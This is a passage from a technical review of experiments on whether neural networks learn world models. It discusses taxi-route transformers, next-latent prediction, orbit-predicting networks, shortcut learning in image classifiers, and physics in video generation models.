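### The effect of the routes

Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to the other taxi networks, and to a narrower one from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025):

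| Training routes | Layers × width | Tokens in training set | Passes through the data | Intersections decoded at least 90% of the time | Successful detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12 × 768 | 0.12 billion | Until overfitting | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 48 × 1,600 | 1.68 billion | 5 | 17.1% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 48 × 1,600 | 4.74 billion | 1 | 99.6% | 63.1% |
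| Random walks | 48 × 384 | 4.74 billion | 6 | 99.7% | 77.5% |

The shortest-path network differs from the large random-walk network in size and amount of data as well as in its routes, so comparing those two can't isolate the effect of the routes. The noisy shortest-path network is a better comparison because it is the same size as the large random-walk network and was trained on more tokens, counting repeats. It still did almost as badly as the small shortest-path network.

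Going from exact to noisy shortest paths increased the data 14-fold and the network's size about 17-fold, with hardly any improvement. The random walks contain almost three times as many different tokens as the noisy routes, but I think this is unlikely to explain the jump from 17 to nearly 100 per cent, and the kind of route seems to matter most.

The 12.7 per cent figure understates how much the shortest-path network represents. In a separate experiment on that network, averaged directions identified the intersection 54 per cent of the time, while a trained linear probe identified it 92 per cent of the time. Much of the information is there in a different form. However, edits based on the probe's directions redirected the taxi in only about a fifth of cases, and the network's failure under detours doesn't depend on which probe is used.

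The two random-walk networks also show that a more accurate map does not necessarily mean better navigation. The narrower network handled detours better than the wider one even though its map was no more accurate, perhaps because it trained for longer. On long trips, it lost track of its location about a third as often as the wider network.

### Why wandering makes the map worth learning

On a random walk, the next turn could be any street that leaves the current intersection, so the best prediction is roughly a list of the legal turns there. The network has to track its position to produce that list. On a shortest path, it can largely predict the next turn from the destination and the last few turns.

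A made-up example shows how much a map can lower the training loss, defined here as the average of −ln(probability given to the correct turn), on random walks and on shortest paths. Suppose an intersection has two exits and a random walk takes each half the time. A network that has tracked the taxi's position gives each exit a probability of ½, for a loss of ln 2 = 0.69. One that has lost track and spreads its prediction evenly over four directions has a loss of ln 4 = 1.39, so the map lowers the loss by 0.69 per turn. Now suppose that taxis on shortest paths go straight on at 95 per cent of intersections and otherwise turn right. A network that always predicts these percentages has a loss of 0.20, so a perfect map could lower its loss by at most 0.20 per turn.

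Shortest paths also do little to teach a network the difference between an illegal turn and an inefficient one, because neither appears in the data. Balogh and Jelasity make the same point about illegal and bad moves in chess. The network needs this distinction after a detour, when the taxi may be somewhere no efficient route would have taken it. The taxi networks fit this explanation, since both shortest-path networks learned a working goal compass despite their poor maps.

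*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast on 4×4 grids. Every grid had new place names, so the networks had to learn how to build a map from each route. One network predicted the next step of random walks. Erasing the earlier directions at its eighth layer did not affect its ability to complete a loop, so it no longer needed them by then. Networks trained to output shortest paths depended on the earlier directions at every layer.

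One of the shortest-path networks later trained with random walks in its input, but its loss was still computed only on the shortest path in its output. It handled larger grids better but kept its old method. This suggests that a network may have to predict random walks, not just receive them as input, to learn a map. But it may also have kept its old method because it had learned that method before it received any random walks.

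Chess fits this pattern less well. Human games may vary enough to teach a model many of the rules, whereas a trip usually has only one shortest path. If so, learning the structure depends on whether the data make it useful for prediction, and random moves are only one way to produce such data.

### A faithful map or an incoherent one

Vafa and Beckmann disagree partly about what counts as a world model. Vafa and colleagues judge a network by its behaviour, and say it has recovered the map if it accepts every legal route and no others. The random-walk network fails this test regardless of what it represents internally. Beckmann and colleagues ask what the network represents and whether it uses that representation.

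I find Beckmann's account of what training taught the random-walk network more convincing than Vafa's. An incoherent map would not explain why editing the position redirects the taxi correctly, or why strengthening the position signal prevents some of the errors. Vafa's inference from the reconstructed map fails because errors that cluster in unfamiliar conditions can produce a much stranger map than the same number of random errors.

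Vafa's tests are more informative for someone who has to rely on the network, because nobody could have predicted from the 99.6 per cent figure that more than a third of rides would fail under heavy detours. The two readings differ much less about the shortest-path networks, which had poor maps by most internal measures and failed almost every detour.

### What known worlds leave out

In a known world, researchers can label every state, check every street and change the routes without changing the streets. This let them trace a wrong turn to the model losing track of its position rather than to a missing street. Doing the same for a language model is much harder, because nobody has a complete list of the facts and relations behind its training text.

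These worlds are also unusually simple. Manhattan has a fixed set of intersections, and a given turn at an intersection always leads to the same place. Vafa and colleagues designed their tests for such worlds, with a finite number of states and fixed rules. Each taxi network trained on only one city, so every prediction depended on the same streets. Natural text describes many overlapping worlds, often incompletely or wrongly, and a network can predict much of it without modelling any of them in detail.

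## Experiments that change the training objective or the architecture

A taxi network trained on random walks had to track its position to predict the next turn well, so learning a street map helped it predict. Developers can also try to get a network to learn such a map without changing its data, by adding an auxiliary loss or changing how the network processes its input.

### Looking back instead of summarising

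A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size list of numbers, which must hold any earlier information it will use later. A transformer keeps activations for every earlier token, and its attention layers can read any of them at each step. It therefore doesn't have to compute the taxi's location until the next turn depends on it.

Suppose two intersections both have exits to the north and east but lead to different neighbourhoods. On a random walk, the best prediction of the next turn is the same at both. A transformer could have identical final activations at the two intersections and still reach the lowest possible loss, because it can attend to the earlier turns when a later prediction depends on the difference.

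A belief state has to keep the two intersections apart. For a sequence of tokens x₁, …, x_T, a summary bₜ of the first t tokens is a belief state if

P(xₜ₊₁, …, x_T | bₜ) = P(xₜ₊₁, …, x_T | x₁, …, xₜ)

This means the summary gives the same probabilities for the rest of the sequence as all the tokens so far do. Next-token training requires the final activations to do this only for the next token, xₜ₊₁.

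### Predicting the next internal state

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues designed next-latent prediction, which they present in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, to close this gap. ("Latent" here means internal to the network.) During training, a small extra network called the dynamics model receives the transformer's final activations hₜ and the next token xₜ₊₁, and has to predict the transformer's next activations, hₜ₊₁. Their theorem has two conditions:

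- *Next-token consistency*: the output layer gives the correct probabilities for xₜ₊₁ from hₜ alone.
- *Transition consistency*: the dynamics model gives the correct hₜ₊₁ from hₜ and xₜ₊₁ alone.

If both conditions hold exactly, every hₜ is a belief state. The proof works backwards from the end of the sequence. Next-token consistency means the second-to-last activations are enough to predict the last token. Suppose hₜ₊₁ is enough to predict everything after it. The output layer uses hₜ to give the probability of each possible next token, and the dynamics model gives the hₜ₊₁ that would follow each token. Since that hₜ₊₁ is enough to predict the rest of the sequence, hₜ is too.

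The theorem doesn't guarantee a compact summary, because a complete list of past turns is also a belief state and can be updated by adding the latest turn. Any pressure to compress comes from the fixed number of activations and the limited power of the dynamics model. Teoh and colleagues point out that a dynamics model with access to the whole history would remove this pressure, because it could look up the past.

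In practice, training minimises

L = L_token + λ₁L_state + λ₂L_KL

L_token is the usual next-token loss. L_state measures the distance between the predicted and actual next activations. L_KL compares the token probabilities that the output layer computes from the predicted and the actual activations, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights of the extra terms. L_state uses the actual activations as a fixed target, because otherwise the network might make them easy to predict by making them all alike. Developers can discard the dynamics model after training, which leaves an ordinary transformer.

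### Results on routes, sums and text

Teoh and colleagues trained 48-layer transformers on the Manhattan random walks. They compared their method with multi-token prediction, in which the network predicts several future tokens at once, and with a joint version of multi-token prediction, in which the network also receives the intervening tokens. All three methods extended eight steps beyond the next token.

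| Training objective | Valid routes | Compression test | Effective dimensions | Detours completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 65% | 160.1 | 85% |
| Multi-token | 98.1% | 64% | 57.7 | 95% |
| Joint multi-token | 97.1% | 32% | 215.8 | 87% |
| Next-latent | 98.7% | 71% | 52.7 | 95% |

The number of effective dimensions, which the paper calls effective latent rank, estimates how many dimensions a network's activations spread over. A network that used ten dimensions equally would score 10. Next-latent prediction cut the score to a third of what it was with next-token prediction. Multi-token prediction cut it nearly as much and did equally well on detours, so these results do not show that a network needs the belief-state guarantee to cope with them.

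Next-latent prediction had a clearer advantage on Countdown, a puzzle in which the network must combine four numbers to reach a target. To make 24 from 90, 8, 20 and 50, for instance, it could write 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30 and 720 ÷ 30 = 24. Next-token training solved 33.1 per cent of the test puzzles. With a horizon of one extra step, multi-token prediction solved 39.2 per cent and next-latent prediction 54.8 per cent. With a horizon of eight, they solved 57.3 and 58.7 per cent respectively. Most of the mistakes were in the last equation, where the network wrote a false equation ending in the target when no correct one could reach it.

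The loss on the activations, L_state, accounts for most of the gain. At a horizon of one, the network solved 50.7 per cent of puzzles when L_state was the only extra term and 38.2 per cent when L_KL was.

Teoh and colleagues also used a task built to expose a shortcut. The input lists the links of a star-shaped graph, in which several separate arms leave a central node, and the network must write out the path from the centre to the end of one arm. Only the first step, choosing the arm, is hard, because each later node has a single onward link that the network can look up in the list. During ordinary training, the network is given the correct earlier steps, so it can get nearly every token right by following the links, without learning to choose the arm. Next-latent prediction was the only method to solve close to 100 per cent of the graphs at all three sizes. The extra loss also helped Mamba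 on this task, even though Mamba already carries a compressed running state.

The benefits were much smaller on natural text. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text and averaged their accuracy on eight benchmarks. The average was 58.82 per cent with next-token training, compared with 58.79 per cent for next-latent prediction with a horizon of one and 59.21 per cent with a horizon of two. Next-latent prediction also made the models slightly worse at predicting the next token. A model trained on web text has many chances to improve by learning facts and phrases, and a better running summary may add little to its scores on short multiple-choice questions.

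### What multi-token prediction does to a map

Multi-token prediction can compress a network's activations, though no theorem guarantees that it will. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analyse why in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*. When two different histories lead to the same token a few steps later, training on that token tends to pull their activations together. This is useful if the histories end at the same place, but it can also blur the distinction between different places that lead to a common destination.

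Zhong and colleagues show the problem in a linear model with two routes, A → C → E and B → D → E. The model learns only the links in the data when it is trained to predict one step ahead. If it is also trained to predict two steps ahead, it also strengthens a link from A to D, which never occurs in the data. This happens because D leads to E, so giving D some weight after A helps the model predict that E comes two steps after A.

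The effect also appeared in transformers that planned routes on a random graph. The probability they gave to legal moves fell from 99.5 per cent with next-token training to 98.5 per cent when they predicted four tokens. If those rates applied to every move and the network sampled moves from its predicted probabilities, the chance of making 30 legal moves in a row would fall from 86 to 64 per cent.

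Zhong and colleagues reduced the problem by adding two losses. One trains each long-range prediction to match the network's activations after it reads the intervening tokens, and the other ties the prediction to the network's representation of the target token. With these losses, the probability of legal moves recovered to 99.0 per cent. The activations for different routes to the same place also became slightly more alike, so the network lost little of the useful compression.

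On Manhattan shortest paths, this method raised the share of rides completed despite occasional random detours from 69 to 73 per cent, and the compression test score from 11 to 14 per cent. Vafa's switch from shortest paths to random walks had raised the compression score from 10 to 50 per cent, so for this street map, better training routes helped far more than a better objective.

### Inside the taxi networks

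Beckmann and colleagues compared the narrower random-walk network with a next-latent network of the same size, trained on the same routes for the same number of passes:

| Measurement | Next token | Next-latent |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections decoded at least 90% of the time | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Next intersection decoded by the street probe | 81.9% | 94.8% |
| Next intersection in the top five after an edit | 39.7% | 17.5% |
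| Steps on which the network lost its place | 0.56% | 0.24% |
| Successful detours | 77.5% | 78.5% |

The street probe predicts from the network's activations which intersection a given move would lead to. Its improvement is expected under the new objective, because the dynamics model is trained to predict the next state from the current state and a move. The probe therefore measures something close to the training target, so its higher score is weak evidence that the network uses its map more.

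The network's score on the causal test fell. In this test, Beckmann and colleagues insert the direction for one intersection, feed the network a move and check whether the direction for the correct next intersection is among the five that grow most. They doubt the test because its score also fell late in ordinary training, from 59 to 32 per cent, while the street probe kept improving. The test supplies only one past position, so a network that has come to rely on several may fail it. This explanation is plausible, but the better street map still lacks causal confirmation.

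The ten-point gain on detours also shrank to one point when Beckmann and colleagues tested it by forcing the legal turn that the network rated least likely. Teoh and colleagues had forced random legal turns on trips of up to 50 moves. The network with next-latent training lost its place less often than the next-token network, but when it did, it recovered within five moves 77 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for the next-token network.

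### A probe for inductive bias

The experiments on planetary orbits began with a transfer test that Vafa, Chang and colleagues call an inductive-bias probe. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, they retrain a network on many small invented datasets, rather than on a single task, and look for a pattern in how it extrapolates.

For example, suppose a token moves left or right along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. The investigator assigns each position a random label, 0 or 1, trains the network on a few labelled sequences and has it label new ones. A network that had learned to represent sequences by their final position would give these two the same label, whichever labels the investigator had assigned.

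If m_D(x) is the network's answer to input x after training on dataset D, and φ(x) is the true state, the probe estimates two quantities:

- *Respecting state*: how often m_D(x) = m_D(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′).
- *Distinguishing state*: how often m_D(x) ≠ m_D(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′).

A network that always gave the same answer would pass the first test and fail the second, so both are necessary.

On the five-position line, every network's top prediction was always a legal move. But the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. This fits the idea that networks which must carry their state forward are more likely to organise what they learn around it.

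In Othello, all the networks tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike. Vafa and colleagues see this as a sign that the networks had learned only enough of the board to list the legal moves. But such grouping doesn't always mean that a network has learned so little. The taxi network's directions for intersections with the same exits were also similar, yet it could tell nearly all the intersections apart.

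### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

For the orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions were almost perfect, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999). But it did badly on the inductive-bias probe, giving similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar ones.

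They then retrained it to predict the strength of gravity and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not involve distance. A comparison model that received the true physical state recovered Newton's law from every sample, so the search itself worked. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformer had learned separate heuristics for particular tasks.

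### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues suggest in *From Kepler to Newton* that the transformer lacked something more basic, a representation of which positions are close together. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The tokens start with random representations, so before training, those of neighbouring bins are no more similar than those of bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn the order of the bins from the training data.

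The released network had learned only a rough map of space. The best linear readout of a coordinate from the token representations had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clusters. A network with such a poor map would struggle to calculate distances, and therefore forces. It might still have stored a better map in a form that a linear readout misses.

Using fewer bins helped. In a simpler one-dimensional problem, the error of the map scaled as V^1.33/D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of data, so doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

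Liu, Sanborn and colleagues then dropped the bins and gave new transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. To predict many steps ahead, these networks used their own predictions as input, and at first small errors grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the networks to tolerate such errors, and they then predicted orbits more accurately than the best networks that used bins.

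Even so, a network that could see 100 past positions did not represent forces precisely. A linear probe recovered them with an R² of about 0.9, compared with about 0.998 for the dimensions and orientation of the planet's elliptical orbit. The network seemed to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it, as Kepler might have done before Newton explained the ellipses. When the researchers cut the context to two positions, the R² rose to about 0.999 for forces and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

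Two positions are enough because they reveal both where a planet is and how fast it is moving. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

rₜ₊₁ = 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + aₜΔt²

where r is the planet's position and a its acceleration due to gravity. Take a circular orbit of radius 1, with units chosen so that the acceleration is also 1, and a time step of 0.2. The planet was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). If it continued in a straight line, it would reach (1.020, 0.199). Gravity moves it 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which matches the true position to three decimal places.

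With only these two positions, a network has to compute the pull of gravity to predict well. The equation also makes the probe result less surprising. The acceleration is nearly a weighted sum of three positions, so a linear probe could recover it from any activations that hold the two input positions and an accurate prediction of the third. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues relied on probes to identify both models. It would be stronger evidence if editing the represented force changed the planet's predicted path as expected.

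The networks with longer contexts predicted distant positions more accurately. An ellipse fitted to many noisy positions averages out their errors, while a step-by-step calculation from two positions passes each error on to the next step. A more mechanistic model can therefore predict less accurately, at least in familiar conditions. Every orbit in this dataset was an ellipse, so a network with a long context could predict positions well without learning about forces.

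Like the orrery in Mitchell's comparison, the ellipse model can't show what would happen if the Sun were heavier. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues expect the force model to work better in situations unlike the training data, but they compared prediction errors on the same kind of orbit as in training.

Their results weaken the inference that a network without the force law relies on a collection of heuristics, because a network can fail a test for Newton's model while using another structured model. They do not show that Vafa's network used such a model. The ellipses appeared in new networks, which used continuous coordinates and a simpler set of orbits with a single time step.

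### Attention to relations

Other researchers build a preference for relations into the architecture. In 2024, Webb and colleagues proposed that part of the network should receive only comparisons between items, not the items' own features. They called this general principle the relational bottleneck.

Consider the made-up phrases "ga-ti-ga" and "wo-fe-wo". They share no syllables but have the same pattern, ABA. If a network compares every syllable with every other and writes 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, both phrases give the same table:

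| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A network that receives only this table cannot memorise which syllables occurred, so whatever it learns about ABA also applies to new syllables. Seven-month-old infants can generalise such patterns to new syllables, and networks built on this principle have learned abstract rules from relatively few examples.

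Language needs the features too, since a model has to know which words it is reading. Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026), in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, therefore trained transformers that combine ordinary and relational attention. An ordinary attention unit decides how much weight αᵢⱼ position i should give to each earlier position j, then collects the features xⱼ found there:

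Σⱼ αᵢⱼ xⱼW_v

A relational unit chooses positions in the same way but collects something else:

Σⱼ αᵢⱼ (r(xᵢ, xⱼ)W_r + sᵢⱼW_s)

Here r(xᵢ, xⱼ) is a list of learned comparisons between the two positions, sᵢⱼ is a symbol that identifies the source, such as "four words back", and the W terms are learned weights. In "the keys to the cabinet are", an ordinary unit at "are" can copy features of "keys", but a relational unit can pass on only how the two words compare and the position of "keys".

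Brasoveanu and colleagues trained models on ten million words, very little for a language model, and tested whether they gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a similar ungrammatical one. The best model with relational attention was right 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with 68.2 per cent for the best standard transformer. The gains were largest on aspects of sentence structure such as agreement between subject and verb. Next-latent prediction added 0.83 points in a matched comparison.

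The two kinds of model also differed in their starting weights and some other components, so the 2.5-point difference is not purely an effect of relational attention. Accuracy was highest on average when half the attention units were given to relations, and it tended to fall as that share increased further. Grammar tests are also weak evidence of whether a model represents the situation a text describes, so these results do not show that relational attention produces a better world model.

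### How much of the answer each bias contains

An inductive bias can lead a network to the right structure because it is a good general preference or because the network's designers already knew the structure. The two-position context is close to the second case. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues chose it because Newton's laws make the next position depend on the current position and velocity. The same limit would make a taxi network fail, since the last two turns are not enough to determine which intersection the taxi has reached. Using continuous coordinates involves a milder assumption that nearby points behave alike, which suits positions in space but not arbitrary names.

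With relational attention, the network still has to learn which comparisons matter. Its only built-in assumption is that some rules depend on how items compare rather than on what they are. That assumption holds for the ABA pattern and partly for grammar, but it doesn't help a model learn an isolated fact.

Next-latent prediction assumes even less about the domain, because every sequence has belief states, whatever process produced it. For the same reason, it gives little guidance on which structure to learn. The rest of a planet's orbit can be predicted from its position and velocity, or from its position, its direction of travel and the shape of its ellipse, so both descriptions are belief states. The method may favour whichever is easier for the dynamics model to update. If the ellipse doesn't change, that could well be the second description, which is Kepler's.

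## Experiments on image and video models

A network trained on taxi routes receives each turn as a separate symbol, so "north" is no harder to detect than "east". But in an image, a large patch of colour changes far more of the input than a small outline does, so a network may learn to use the colour long before the outline. Experiments on images and videos can therefore test how the ease of detecting a feature affects whether a network learns the intended rule or a shortcut.

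### Stars, moons and corners

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with this arrangement, but no better than chance when location no longer predicted the answer, because it had learned to use the location of the shapes instead of their appearance.

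Counting white pixels would also have worked, because the moons were smaller. Testing on held-out pictures from the same source would not have exposed either rule. A convolutional network could still have counted pixels, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that it could not have learned the location rule, because it applies the same filters at every position.

### Reliable features and easy ones

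When two features both predict the label, a trained network tends to represent more strongly the one that was easier to decode before training. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used images each combining one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. In a network with random weights, a linear probe decoded colour most accurately, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on labels that two of these features predicted perfectly. After training, colour was much easier to decode than shape, and shape much easier than texture. Training sometimes made the less decodable feature even harder to decode than before.

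Another experiment tested whether a network would rely on an easy feature over a more reliable one. Each input was a list of 32 binary digits. Half of the digits carried an easy feature, which a weighted sum could extract. The other half carried a hard feature, which required an exclusive-or computation, such as checking whether two digits differ. The hard feature matched the label 90 per cent of the time, but the network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched only 80 per cent of the time.

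This is a poor choice statistically. If the features err independently, they disagree in 26 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), and the hard feature is right in 69 per cent of those, so an ideal predictor would follow it whenever the two disagree.

Gradient descent probably explains the result. A small change to one weight lets the network start using the easy feature, which lowers the loss at once. Neither digit in an exclusive-or predicts the label on its own, so several weights have to change together before the loss falls much. By then, the easy feature already accounts for most of the labels. With only 256 training examples, the network could also have memorised the 50 or so for which the easy feature gave the wrong label.

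In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a feature's *predictivity* (how often it indicates the correct label) from its *availability* (how easily the network can extract it). They placed an intended feature and a shortcut along different random directions in an input of 100 numbers. Multiplying a feature by a larger number made it more available without changing its predictivity.

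One study compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically best classifier. When both features were 90 per cent predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they favoured the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the other feature. The bias was larger in deeper networks and much smaller in linear ones.

Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for very wide networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. Such a network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of

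a × μ

where a is the amplification and μ is how far each class's average lies from the boundary between the classes, in standard deviations. A predictivity of 90 per cent corresponds to μ = 1.28, and 85 per cent to μ = 1.04. By this rule, an 85 per cent shortcut beats a 90 per cent intended feature once its amplification is about 1.2 times as large. The derivation uses several approximations and gives the direction of the bias, not its size.

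In images, a feature's size had the same effect as amplification. When the colour of a circle and the colour of a square both predicted the label, a standard image classifier relied more on the larger object's colour, even in some cases where it was less predictive. Classifiers trained to recognise types of bird against backgrounds that often matched the type also relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made them more accurate on birds in unexpected places.

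Availability is harder to measure in natural data, where researchers can't set it separately from predictivity. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that its measure of availability rose when the shortcut became more predictive. The measure could also miss a shortcut that the network learned after another.

### Drawing a small blue triangle

A network that has learned colour and shape as separate properties should handle combinations that were not in its training data. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) tested this with diffusion models, which generate an image by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. The training images showed large red circles and three variations that each changed one attribute: large red triangles, small red circles and large blue circles. The researchers then asked the models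 to generate the other four combinations of size, colour and shape.

The model first learned to draw the combinations it had trained on. By around epoch 20 it could draw combinations, such as a small blue circle, that differed from a training combination in one attribute. The small blue triangle differs from every training combination in at least two attributes, and the model could not draw it until around epoch 40.

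That last improvement was sudden because an image is correct only if all three attributes are. If a model gets shape and size right every time but colour only 10 per cent of the time, 10 per cent of its images are correct. Colour was the last attribute this model learned to control, although it was the easiest for Hermann and Lampinen's classifiers to read. How easy a feature is seems to depend on how the network must use it.

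The model failed when two attributes were correlated in the training data. In one training set, the only small shapes were triangles, and the model drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Further training on large blue triangles didn't correct this, and further training on small circles made the model forget other combinations.

These experiments had only eight combinations. In a check on photographs of faces, the model again learned most of the nearer combinations first, but it learned one new combination before those in its training data.

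### More images or more combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, compared the effects of more data and more varied data on image classifiers. They took two attributes with n values each, such as colour and shape, and paired each value with k values of the other attribute during training. With n = 4 and k = 2, the network trained on 8 of the 16 combinations and had to recognise both attributes in the other 8.

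Quadrupling the number of images barely helped, and accuracy was still 60 to 80 per cent lower on new combinations than on familiar ones. But this test used n = 3 and k = 1, so every red object might be a square and every blue one a circle. The network could then infer shape from colour, and it could not learn from such images, however many it saw, which property to use for which label. The result shows that more data does not break a perfect correlation, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of quantity when the combinations already vary.

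With the dataset size fixed and only one combination per value missing, accuracy on the missing combinations rose as the attributes gained more values, probably because the remaining correlation between attributes weakened. If red appears with two of three shapes, knowing that an object is red rules out a third of the possible shapes, but if red appears with nine of ten, it rules out only a tenth. Accuracy also rose when the number of values stayed fixed and more combinations were added.

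The networks' internal representations changed as well:

- With less than 10 per cent of the possible combinations in training, the networks represented even the individual attributes poorly.
- Between about 25 and 75 per cent, a linear probe could read each attribute, and accuracy on new combinations reached 60 to 80 per cent.
- Above 75 per cent, the representation of an object became close to a sum of one vector for its colour and another for its shape. Accuracy on new combinations passed 90 per cent on most of the datasets.

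If a model represents an image as the sum of a vector for its colour and a vector for its shape, new combinations are predictable. Subtracting the representation of a red circle from that of a red square leaves the difference between a square and a circle. Adding this difference to the representation of a blue circle gives that of a blue square. Uselis and colleagues prove that if representations are exact sums and the vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the others. But their networks developed such representations only when trained on most of the combinations.

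Large pretrained models already had some of this structure. Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP, which learned by matching images to captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. With two combinations per value, the better model exceeded 90 per cent accuracy on some attributes in every dataset, but neither did so on all attributes. They chose the best version of each network by its score on the test images, so their accuracy figures are optimistic. They also varied only two labelled attributes of single objects, and real scenes have many more.

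### Video models and simple physics

Video allows a stricter test, because researchers can check whether a model has learned how objects move as well as what they look like. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained diffusion models on simulated videos of simple shapes that moved, fell and collided. Each model received the first frame or frames and generated the rest. They tested the models on familiar conditions, on new combinations of familiar objects, and on sizes and speeds outside the training range.

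In familiar conditions, the largest model's average error in the speed of a steadily moving ball was 0.012, close to the measurement error of 0.010, but outside the training range it was 0.427. More training data did not reliably reduce the error outside that range. A medium-sized model's error was 0.433 with 30,000 training videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

For new combinations, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight types of object, which gives 70 possible sets. Human judges marked the generated videos that looked physically impossible:

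| Sets of objects in training | Training videos | Impossible videos, familiar sets | Impossible videos, new sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

A smaller model trained on 60 sets produced impossible videos for 24 per cent of new scenes, so model size helped too. Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should add combinations rather than just more videos. That is plausible, but this experiment increased both together. Spreading 0.6 million videos over all 60 sets would have been a cleaner test.

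### Copying the nearest case

Kang and colleagues argue that their models imitated similar training videos instead of applying laws of motion. In their clearest experiment, the training videos showed only red balls and blue squares. The model was then given opening frames showing a blue ball or a red square. In all 1,400 tests, it turned blue balls into blue squares and red squares into red balls. Objects kept their shape in every training video, but the model had learned that blue things are square. In similar tests that set attributes against each other, colour had the most influence, followed by size, speed and shape.

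Another experiment trained video models on fast balls and tested them on slow ones. When all the training balls moved to the right, the model tended to speed the slow balls up. When the training videos included mirror images, some slow balls suddenly reversed direction. A model that had learned inertia would have kept each ball's speed and direction constant. It is less clear that the reversals came from copying the nearest training example, because a ball moving right at speed 1 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5. If the model was copying, it must have matched the balls on something other than velocity.

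The models could also fill gaps in the training data if the gaps were not too wide. When the training videos left out a wide range of middle speeds, the models shifted balls in that range towards the speeds they had trained on, but when the gap was narrower, they mostly got the missing speeds right. They also predicted collisions well for combinations of speeds that were missing from the training data but within its range. The models therefore did more than replay stored videos, but they did not learn a law that holds at any speed.

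Newer video models produce much more convincing physics. According to *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025), Google's Veo 3 can show a basketball bouncing down stairs with motion that fits gravity and conservation of momentum. Such examples are hard to interpret because outsiders can't check whether a commercial model trained on similar videos. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) adds that an apple may fall in a generated video because the model has learned the dynamics or because the text prompt described the fall.

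Recent tests still find the kind of weaknesses that Kang and colleagues described. *Apple-π* (2026) reports that current video models generally do worse when one physical law takes over from another, for instance when the speed an object gains by falling determines what happens next. They also do worse on real scenes than on simulated ones, though the laws are the same. *Phantom* (2026) suggests that the training objective is the cause, since a model can predict plausible frames without representing physical quantities. It proposes predicting hidden physical quantities along with the video.

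### Predicting pixels or representations

A model that predicts pixels has to account for every leaf and shadow, though most of these details have nothing to do with how objects behave. V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, instead predicts its own internal representation of a hidden part of the video, so it can leave out details it can't predict. Next-latent prediction does much the same for text.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested a video model with a method from infant psychology. They showed the model two nearly identical videos, one of which contained an impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears. They measured the model's "surprise" as the distance between the representation it predicted and the one it computed from the actual frames. The model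 passed if this distance was larger for the impossible video.

V-JEPA scored 98, 66 and 62 per cent on three benchmarks, where guessing would score 50. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than an untrained network. A version of V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of video still did better than chance. V-JEPA succeeded on tests of whether hidden objects continue to exist, but on tests of collisions it was not significantly better than an untrained network.

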